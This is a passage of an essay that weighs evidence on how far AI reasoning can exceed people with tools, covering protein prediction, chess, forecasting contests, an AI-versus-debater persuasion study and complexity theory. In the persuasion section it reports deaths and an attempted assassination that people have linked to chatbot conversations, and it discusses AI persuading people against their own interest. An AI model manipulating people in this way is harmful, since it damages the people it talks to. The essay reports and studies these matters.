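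Researchers knew the underlying physics throughout. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that simulating the forces takes too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, and that the available models of those forces were not accurate enough. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun using a statistical shortcut by around 2010. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, because a change in one may work only if the other changes to fit. A program can line up the sequences of related proteins, look for pairs of residues that vary together, and infer that they touch. Researchers could also start from the known structure of a related protein, called a template.

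Since 1994, researchers have tested such methods every two years in an experiment called CASP. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and teams predict their shapes. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, improved accuracy on the hardest class of proteins by more than 20 percent, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*. Two years later DeepMind entered a completely different system, AlphaFold 2. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that AlphaFold 2's models were often essentially indistinguishable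 from the experimental ones.

The other teams also had computers and access to public databases of sequences and structures. In this case, people with ordinary tools worked for decades and still left a large gap, which a different kind of system closed.

### Did AlphaFold find a better abstraction?

The design of AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on abstractions that people already had. Its inputs include the aligned sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, templates. One part of the network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues and updates each entry using triangles of residues. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so two sides of a triangle carry information about the third. A protein of 300 residues has 27 million such triples, counting every order. The network applies 48 blocks of these and other updates, then feeds its output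 back in to refine it.

AlphaFold's table covers every pair of residues, and some steps combine information along the whole chain, so Towell's explanation that it relates all the parts at once is partly right. But the triangle updates relate only three residues at a time, which is within the limit Halford measured for people. The program's advantage in those updates comes from processing millions of triples repeatedly.

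People chose the table, the triangles and the aligned sequences. Training on known structures then set the numbers that determine how the network weighs each piece of evidence, and nobody has managed to write those down as rules. Physics played little direct part at the end. The program adjusts its finished structure with a standard model of the physical forces, but Jumper and colleagues found that this only removes impossible bond geometry and does not improve accuracy. AlphaFold 2 is best described as a much better use of known abstractions, combined with regularities learned in training.

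The cases where such programs still fail support this description. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round of CASP. For most single proteins, predictions now match experiments to about within experimental error, so no reasoner could improve them much, though very large proteins are still difficult. For complexes of several proteins, the contacts between the parts score about 0.8 out of 1, which probably leaves room to improve. Antibodies bound to their targets are harder, and three of the eight such cases had poor results, probably because evolution leaves no record of matching changes between an antibody and its target, and the statistical shortcut relies on that record.

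RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, is harder still to predict. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that no prediction for a previously unseen natural RNA scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and places the field in a "pre-AlphaFold era". In 2026 *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* found that even the best predictions for assemblies of several RNA molecules rarely got the overall arrangement right. Programs also predict a molecule's alternative shapes poorly unless they have a template.

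The RNA results count against Towell's explanation. AlphaFold 3 can relate as many parts of an RNA molecule as of a protein, but on RNA it did worse than the best group, which combined deep learning with a traditional method. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that experimenters have solved far fewer RNA structures, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. Being able to relate many parts was apparently not enough without a large collection of solved structures like the one experimenters had built up for proteins over decades.

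### Laws too diffuse to explain

AlphaFold may be the best example so far of Noah Smith's cloud laws. The physics of proteins is simple to state but too laborious to compute. The network seems to have learned a shortcut from sequence to shape that is quick to compute, though nobody can state it. AlphaFold fits Smith's idea better than his own example, language, because people already produce language fluently without knowing its rules.

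Smith thinks that groups of people would miss such laws, but another example on Noahpinion suggests that groups can sometimes use what none of their members can explain. Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows how the company does it, because the knowledge is spread across its employees as many small tricks. If so, a group of people with ordinary tools has found and used a regularity too diffuse to write down.

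Groups are slow at this, however. Smith says Chinese refiners took four decades to build up the tricks that make their rare earths cheap. He expects AI to find such improvements much faster from sensor data, but he offers no measurements to support this forecast.

### Running a model one does not understand

A biologist who uses AlphaFold to find the shape of a protein gets the same answer as the program. She can also tell roughly how far to trust it, because AlphaFold 2 estimates its own accuracy for each residue. Across 10,795 protein chains, the estimates correlated with the true accuracy at 0.76. She can check a prediction by experiment too, as Towell acknowledges. Understanding how the program reached the answer may add little for her purposes.

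Her position is weaker when the program fails. She can't tell from its millions of numbers what information about RNA it lacks, and if she has no independent way to check an answer, she has to take it on trust. The tool improves her results on the problems it covers, but she can't apply what it has learned to a new one.

The answer also depends on what counts as a tool. If tools include any AI system that people can run, then people with tools will always match machines. That would be true by definition, so it wouldn't show how far a machine's ability can exceed that of its users. To make the comparison informative, we have to ask how much of a machine's knowledge people can learn themselves, or how much a person still adds to the machine.

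### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts are recognisable in the numbers inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

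They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, to apply to the numbers, z, that the network computes for a chess position. For each starting position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had rejected. They then searched for the list with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, for which

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. Such a v gives the preferred plan at least as high a score throughout, so it may capture a reason for choosing the plan. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.)

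Schut and colleagues rejected most of the candidate concepts as useless or already familiar. They kept a concept only if they could find an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions but could learn to choose them from examples. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games were not consistently better than human games for describing them.

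Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, without labels or explanations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
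| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that slightly weakened the black king's position. In the line AlphaZero had calculated, the bishop then returned to the grandmaster's square, and AlphaZero later gave up its queen for two lesser pieces. That sacrifice worked only because of the small weakness the pawn move had created.

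The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers also favoured concepts that another program could learn quickly, so the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb. Still, the results are some evidence against Smith's view that human communication is a bottleneck, because the grandmasters seem to have picked up some of the concepts from a few examples, even though the researchers could describe them only loosely.

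Other fields may be less favourable than chess. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI will probably share people's concepts of everyday things such as dogs and chairs, but will invent unfamiliar ones in mathematics and physics, where people keep replacing their concepts with better ones. Even in chess, the world's best players missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson.

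### When the tool outgrows its user

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but with them the match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an open tournament for teams of people and computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers and were unusually good at deciding which positions to examine and which program's analysis to trust.

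This worked because the engines of the time still made mistakes that a person could catch. Engines are now far stronger than any player, and someone who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Direct tests of teams against today's engines are scarce, but correspondence chess gives some indirect evidence. Players have days for each move, and the main federation allows engines. Most games between the top players end in draws, so whatever the people add rarely changes the result. But chess is probably a draw with perfect play, which could hide a small human contribution.

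Protein prediction may be heading the same way. For much of CASP's history, teams that adjusted their predictions by hand beat fully automatic servers. In 2024 a server had the best results of any single entrant on individual proteins. Programs still make more errors on protein complexes, and for these Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues refined their predictions by hand using evidence from published papers. They report in *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* (2025) that their group ranked first. But the same server led on Kryshtafovych and colleagues' measure of contacts between proteins.

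## When does better reasoning change the outcome?

Two steps in Gwern's chain assume that a small advantage brings only a small reward, even in the long run, but this can be false. Gwern gives the examples of a horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second and a delivery company, whose profit is only a few percent of its revenue. If the company's profit is 3 percent of revenue and better route planning saves another 1 percent, its profit rises by a third, at least until its rivals plan equally well. But the best tour found so far of 1.9 million cities is already so close to the shortest possible that better planning would save almost nothing.

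A small increase in size can improve the outcome a lot or not at all. Competition and long chains of steps tend to make the improvement larger, and randomness limits it.

### Competition

Chess has a standard way to measure an advantage. The *Elo system*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating and converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

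E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player has an expected score of 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating and 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. After each game, the player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less.

Gwern applies the formula to Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, and Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, at 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. If there are no draws, Komodo wins 94 percent of games and 99.8 percent of best-of-five matches, so Carlsen would win about one game in 16 but only about one match in 500.

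Allowing for draws makes Carlsen's chances worse. Suppose Komodo's average score of 0.94 per game comes from winning 88 percent of the games and drawing the other 12 percent. Komodo then fails to win the match only if all five games are draws, which happens about once in 40,000 matches.

Engines have improved since 2016. Stockfish, now the leading engine, is rated above 3600 on one of the main computer rating lists, which implies an expected score of about 0.98 against Carlsen at his peak. This figure is rough because engines and people are rated in separate pools of players.

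An edge too small to notice in a single game becomes decisive over many. If there are no draws, a player who wins 55 percent of games wins 59 percent of five-game matches, 84 percent of 101-game matches and more than 99.9 percent of 1,001-game matches.

Extra computation can give a program a large advantage of this kind even when it barely increases how far ahead the program searches. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other, with one version searching a half-move (one player's turn) further ahead. The extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points, though less once both versions were searching deeply. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, but in a well-ordered search each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about six, the square root of 35. A machine a thousand times as fast can therefore search nearly four half-moves further,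 which at 200 points each gives it an advantage of almost 800 points, or an expected score of 0.99. Games between near-identical programs exaggerate such gains, and modern engines search more selectively, but the calculation shows how a few extra half-moves can decide almost every game.

Draws reduce the gain from better reasoning when both sides are already very good. In 2017 AlphaZero played 1,200 games against Stockfish from openings popular with human players, winning 290, losing 24 and drawing 886. It scored only 0.61 points per game, equivalent to a lead of fewer than 80 rating points. Organisers of engine tournaments now often start games from positions that favour one side, because otherwise almost all would be drawn. If chess is a draw with perfect play, even a perfect player will score little more than half the points against an opponent who hardly ever makes a mistake. The same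 engine can therefore have a huge outcome gain against Carlsen and a slight one against another engine. If two rivals both acquire it, they may end up level again.

### Familiar ideas, applied more accurately

Chess engines could beat people because they use ideas that people lack or because they make better use of ideas that people already have. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues mostly for the second explanation. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Like human players, engines play to control the centre, protect the king and restrict the opponent's options, but they do it more consistently. Experts can usually list the points for and against an engine's move, even if they can't say why the engine preferred it to another good one. The essay compares human chess concepts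 to the Greek philosophers' idea that the Earth is a sphere, which was roughly right even though Newton later corrected it to a slightly flattened one.

If this is right, people already had most of the right abstractions for chess, as the sceptic would expect. They still lose nearly every game to a reasoner that applies those abstractions more accurately, so better reasoning can make a large difference to the outcome even when the right abstractions are known.

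Commenters on the essay replied that Go seems different. Go programs play openings that experts considered bad in 2015, such as invading a corner very early, and human players have since adopted them. One commenter suggested that surprises increase with the number of strategies a game allows: perfect play at tic-tac-toe holds none, chess programs found a few, and Go programs found more. If the trend continues, we should expect more unfamiliar ideas in science or business, where there are far more possible strategies. Three games are weak evidence for a trend, though the direction is plausible.

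The essay also uses chess to show that superhuman skill can't overcome every disadvantage. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and estimates that it would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. The 1500 estimate is probably too low, because programs trained to play at a material disadvantage have beaten strong human players in fast games when starting without a knight or even a queen. Still, some handicaps would be too large for any program, since a lone king cannot win.

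### Long tasks

A small difference in reliability can matter as much as a small edge in a competition. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, then the probability of success is pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

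On a ten-step task, someone who is 99.9 percent reliable on each step does only slightly better than someone who is 99 percent reliable. On a thousand-step task, the first succeeds more than a third of the time and the second almost never. Someone who cuts their error rate to a tenth can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions. People notice and correct many of their mistakes, and a check that catches nine mistakes out of ten raises reliability from 99 percent to 99.9 percent, so careful checking can substitute for a better reasoner. But a misunderstanding at the start can make a whole project worthless even if every later step is flawless.

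METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon at just under an hour and its 80 percent horizon at about 15 minutes. If failures came at a constant rate, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. It was about a quarter, so tasks had to be somewhat shorter to reach 80 percent reliability than a constant failure rate would predict.

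METR estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Under the constant-rate model, a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent would mean about five hours at 80 percent and 14 minutes at 99 percent. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score, so the horizons may not apply to work that has vague goals or involves other people.

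Advantages can also multiply across abilities. Gwern describes scientific output as perhaps the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. Someone with a 10 percent advantage in each of five such factors would produce 61 percent more. Greater intelligence alone would add less, since a 10 percent advantage in one factor raises output by only 10 percent.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even small advantages "can compound extremely quickly". But an advantage that grows by 1 percent a year takes about 70 years to double, while one that grows by 10 percent a month takes less than eight months. As a historical example, the supplement suggests that the Spanish conquistadors turned relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance. But they also had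 local allies, and they brought diseases that killed a large part of the population they were fighting, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from better reasoning.

### How far ahead can anyone predict?

Better reasoning helps less when the outcome depends on chance or missing information. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that prediction has limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Their main examples are chaotic systems such as the weather. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

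A short calculation shows how little a better starting measurement helps. Let δ be the error in the measured starting state and λ the rate of its exponential growth, so that the error after t days is δe^(λt). If the forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ, then it remains useful until a time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose the error doubles every two days, so that λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the starting error is a hundredth of the largest useful error, the forecast lasts 13.3 days. With measurements ten times as accurate, it lasts 19.9 days. Each further tenfold improvement also adds less than a week.

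In the real atmosphere, better measurement probably extends forecasts less, because small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. An error in the position of a thunderstorm can double within hours. Once forecasters have measured the large weather systems well, further accuracy extends the forecast by only hours and then minutes, so there may be a fixed limit to how far ahead they can predict, however good their measurements are.

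These limits apply to every reasoner. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people aren't necessarily close to them. Weather forecasting supports this view. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, a program trained on past weather, beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of the measures compared, for forecasts of up to ten days. It didn't need a new network of instruments to do this.

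A reasoner may also not need a long forecast. Heninger and Johnson note that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it will rain in April, even when they can't predict its exact state. And someone who can act on a system can correct errors before they grow. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A person balancing a broom can't predict where it will lean in a minute but can keep it upright by making small corrections several times a second. Control works only when the reasoner can push the system hard enough and often enough, which nobody can yet do with the weather.

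### Irreducible error

*Irreducible error* is the error that remains in a prediction even when someone uses all the available information perfectly. A forecast of a single event shows how it limits the value of skill. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, an event has probability p, and a forecaster gives it probability q. A common way to score the forecast is to square the difference between q and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is

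p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.22. This advantage is small and hard to detect, because luck affects the gap between their scores on any one question far more than the difference in skill does. It would take roughly 340 such questions before the average gap was twice its standard error.

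The irreducible part can still shrink if someone finds more information. Suppose further reading would divide these events into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A forecaster who did the reading would have an average penalty of 0.17, below the supposed minimum of 0.21. Whether an error is irreducible depends on which information counts as available. The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". But much of the information relevant to a forecast is already public, and people don't have time to read it.

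In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI easily beats people at chess, which they attribute to speed, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like it. They think that in many areas the irreducible error is high and people are already "essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expect this to hold particularly for teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

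They acknowledge the predictions are not yet precise. For example, it is unclear how far to excuse people for well-known weaknesses such as limited patience or poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen).

Poor human performance doesn't by itself show that a task has high irreducible error. Sotala reports a classification of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers perform badly. The second group may do badly because outcomes are noisy, or because their feedback is too slow or unclear to learn from. If the problem is feedback, a machine could do much better. Developers can give an AI forecaster only the information available before some past event, compare its forecast with what happened, and run it again with different instructions. A person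 can't forget the outcome and try again. The method fails, however, if the AI learned the outcome in training.

### AI forecasters in 2026

There was already evidence that ordinary forecasters fell short of the accuracy that is possible. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that *superforecasters*, the best performers in forecasting tournaments, could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the test is whether AI can clearly outperform superforecasters.

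AI had not caught up with the best human forecasters by the start of 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, concluded that AI forecasters were better than the public but worse than the best people. In February, Metaculus (2026), a large forecasting website, still rated its professional forecasters above AI. It projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test of forecasting called ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that the gap between the best AI systems and elite forecasters was closing. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells its own superforecasters'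 forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound, because the people in the comparison have had no chance to use newer tools or to answer the same questions as the newest models.

ForecastBench is also only partly a test of geopolitics. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and others are generated automatically from databases of economic statistics, share prices and political violence. Skill at forecasting share prices is weak evidence of skill at forecasting elections.

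*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared each ForecastBench entrant's forecasts on the market questions with the market price the entrant had received with the question. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than they would have by copying the price. After allowing for the number of entrants, Dominus found that none reliably beat the price. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median of the superforecasters.

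We would expect this if the market price's error were already near the irreducible minimum. But noise alone could hide a modest advantage, as in the example that needed 340 questions. A tie could also be temporary, since a steadily improving AI will match people for a while before it passes them.

AI systems came first, second and fifth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest that ended on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People came third and fourth. It was the first time an AI had won the seasonal cup. The questions covered a wide range of events, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

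The cup is the strongest of these results against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it doesn't refute it. The cup covered only one season, not all the questions were geopolitical, and people competed individually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize teams with tools. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

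Some developers have also made money. FutureSearch reported a 6 percent gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, equivalent to almost 16 doublings. Gains can compound this way because a trader who keeps finding mispriced bets can reinvest the winnings. This doesn't conflict with Dominus's finding, because a trader bets only where he thinks the price is wrong, while a ForecastBench entrant can't skip questions. But the Preseen developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and the luckiest of many traders would do extremely well even without much skill.

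The AI forecasters seem to have improved largely because they read quickly and widely. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because such research takes too long. A team with time and translators could have found the same facts, so tools can supply part of the advantage, as Chollet would expect. The advantage is still evidence against the view that speed rarely matters outside games.

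AI systems may still have room to improve on harder kinds of forecast, such as conditional forecasts. These estimate the chance of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a given party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts because they describe the consequences of a choice.

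*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, claims that events are already falsifying both of their predictions. Its evidence on forecasting was that AI had passed the median member of the public and was on course to match superforecasters. But the prediction allows for AI matching superforecasters. It would be falsified only if AI systems kept a clear lead over teams of trained people on geopolitical questions, with both sides forecasting at the same time. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) begins a comparison closer to that test. It sets forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, so their accuracy can be compared as the outcomes become known.

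### Persuasion

People do much worse against AI in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI assigned to increase their agreement, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

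The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Some debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

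| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. The highest was a coached debater's, at 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. People were evidently not close to the limit of what was achievable in these conversations.

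The AI's advantage appears to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' speed and told it to write messages of similar length, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

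At equal speed, people and AI were about equally persuasive, which fits Chollet's view that people reason nearly as well as possible and mainly lack speed. The support is weak, because limiting an AI to 50-word messages may suppress skills it would otherwise use, and two persuaders can tie without both being at the optimum. The experiment also shows that tools don't automatically make people fast enough. Hackenburg and colleagues had prevented debaters from pasting in prepared answers, but even with pasting allowed, someone would have to choose the right passage within a second.

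In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, they found no remaining effect on donations. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so a friend or a salesperson in the same room might do better than the debaters.

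A persuader who talks to thousands of people needs only to shift the average, and the AI did this without being able to predict any one person's reply. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, since even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how someone will respond, but that would not rule out persuasion at this scale.

These results undermine the claim that people are near the limit in persuasion, but they don't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. The prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interest, and neither changing one's mind about a policy nor giving away part of a £1 bonus fits that description. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which participants could give up £20 to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. *AI is not normal technology* cites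 deaths and an attempted assassination that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases are closer to the prediction, but they include no comparison with trained human persuaders. An experiment making that comparison would have to try to talk people into harming themselves, so the evidence will more likely come from records of fraud, where both human and AI swindlers persuade people to give up money they can't afford to lose.

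## Can conceptual efficiency be measured?

A forecaster's average error can't fall below the irreducible error, so anyone who knew that minimum could work out how close people come to it. Chollet's claim that people are near an optimum covers much more than forecasting, because it concerns *conceptual efficiency*, which is how much problem-solving a reasoner gets from a given amount of experience, prior knowledge and computation through the concepts it forms and uses. Checking the claim would require measuring this efficiency and knowing its highest possible value. Theorists have tried to define the best possible description, program and learner, but each definition depends on a choice that the theory doesn't settle.

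### The shortest description

A good concept lets someone describe many cases briefly. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure brevity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string on a chosen universal machine. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short program with a loop can print them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Of the 2^n strings that are n bits long, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs that short.

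One can also think of a concept as a program, such as one that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The best concept is then the shortest program that sorts them well enough, and a person's distance from it is how many bits longer her program is.

Unfortunately, no procedure can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program did. Someone could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. The enlarged program might be 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. (If the program were longer than a million bits, a larger number would produce the same contradiction.)

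People can still find upper limits on a string's complexity, because any program that prints the string is at least that long. But they can't always rule out a shorter program by trying them all, because some keep running and there may be no way to tell whether they will ever stop. Chaitin also proved that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a limit above which nobody can use the axioms to prove the complexity of a particular string, even though almost all strings are above the limit. Someone could therefore have the best possible concept for a complicated subject without anyone being able to prove that it's the best.

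### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the universal machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Suppose one language has a built-in instruction for mirror images and another has one for counting holes. The shortest programs for two concepts might then have these lengths:

| Concept | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical shape | 120 bits | 170 bits |
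| Shape with an even number of holes | 150 bits | 140 bits |

Symmetry is the simpler concept in the first language and the even number of holes is simpler in the second, though neither language is wrong.

Such differences are limited because a translator lets the first language's programs run on the second machine, so no complexity rises by more than the translator's length. As Chollet notes, complexity is therefore the same on all universal machines up to a constant. In the example, the translator must have at least 50 bits, because the symmetry program grows from 120 to 170 bits. Two concepts are certain to keep their order if their lengths differ by more than the combined length of the translators in both directions. But a translator between two real programming languages usually takes many thousands of bits, so the constant can easily determine the ranking of concepts a few hundred bits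 long.

The constant also affects how fast someone learns. Suppose a learner halves a concept's starting probability for every bit in its program. In the first language, the program for symmetry is 30 bits shorter than the one for an even number of holes, so she starts out considering symmetry about a billion (2³⁰) times as likely. If the correct rule is about holes, she needs thirty observations, each twice as likely under that rule as under symmetry, before she considers the two equally likely. In the second language, the program for holes is 30 bits shorter, so a learner who uses it starts out considering the correct rule about a billion times as likely.

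If symmetry is the correct rule, the first learner has the advantage instead. Thirty extra observations hardly matter to a learner who will see millions, but they matter a great deal in a puzzle with three examples. Anyone could also make people look optimal by choosing a language in which human concepts have the shortest programs.

### Universal problem solvers

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include running time, although computation is part of conceptual efficiency. In 1973 Leonid Levin described *universal search*, a method that takes time into account and works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. It runs every possible program at once, gives a program of L bits about 1/2^L of the time, and checks whatever each one prints. If some L-bit program solves the problem in t steps, universal search solves it in roughly 2^L × t steps.

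The factor 2^L doesn't depend on the size of the number to be factored, so the running time of universal search grows no faster with that size than the running time of the best program anyone will ever write. But for a program of only 100 bits, 2^L is about 10³⁰, so universal search would take about 4 × 10²² years to do a calculation that takes the program one second.

Marcus Hutter published a method in 2002 that avoids the large factor. It searches through proofs for programs proven to solve the problem within a time limit, and runs the one with the lowest limit found so far. Its running time is at most about five times the limit for any such program, plus the time needed to compute the limits and a constant for the proof search. This constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for a 1,000-bit proof.

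Both methods can be described in a page, and both are optimal in a sense that theorists of algorithms often use, which ignores constants. No superintelligence could beat universal search at factoring by more than a constant factor, but that constant is so large that nobody would use universal search to factor numbers in practice. The practical differences between a child, an expert and a machine can all lie within such constants, so anyone claiming that people are near the optimum has to account for them.

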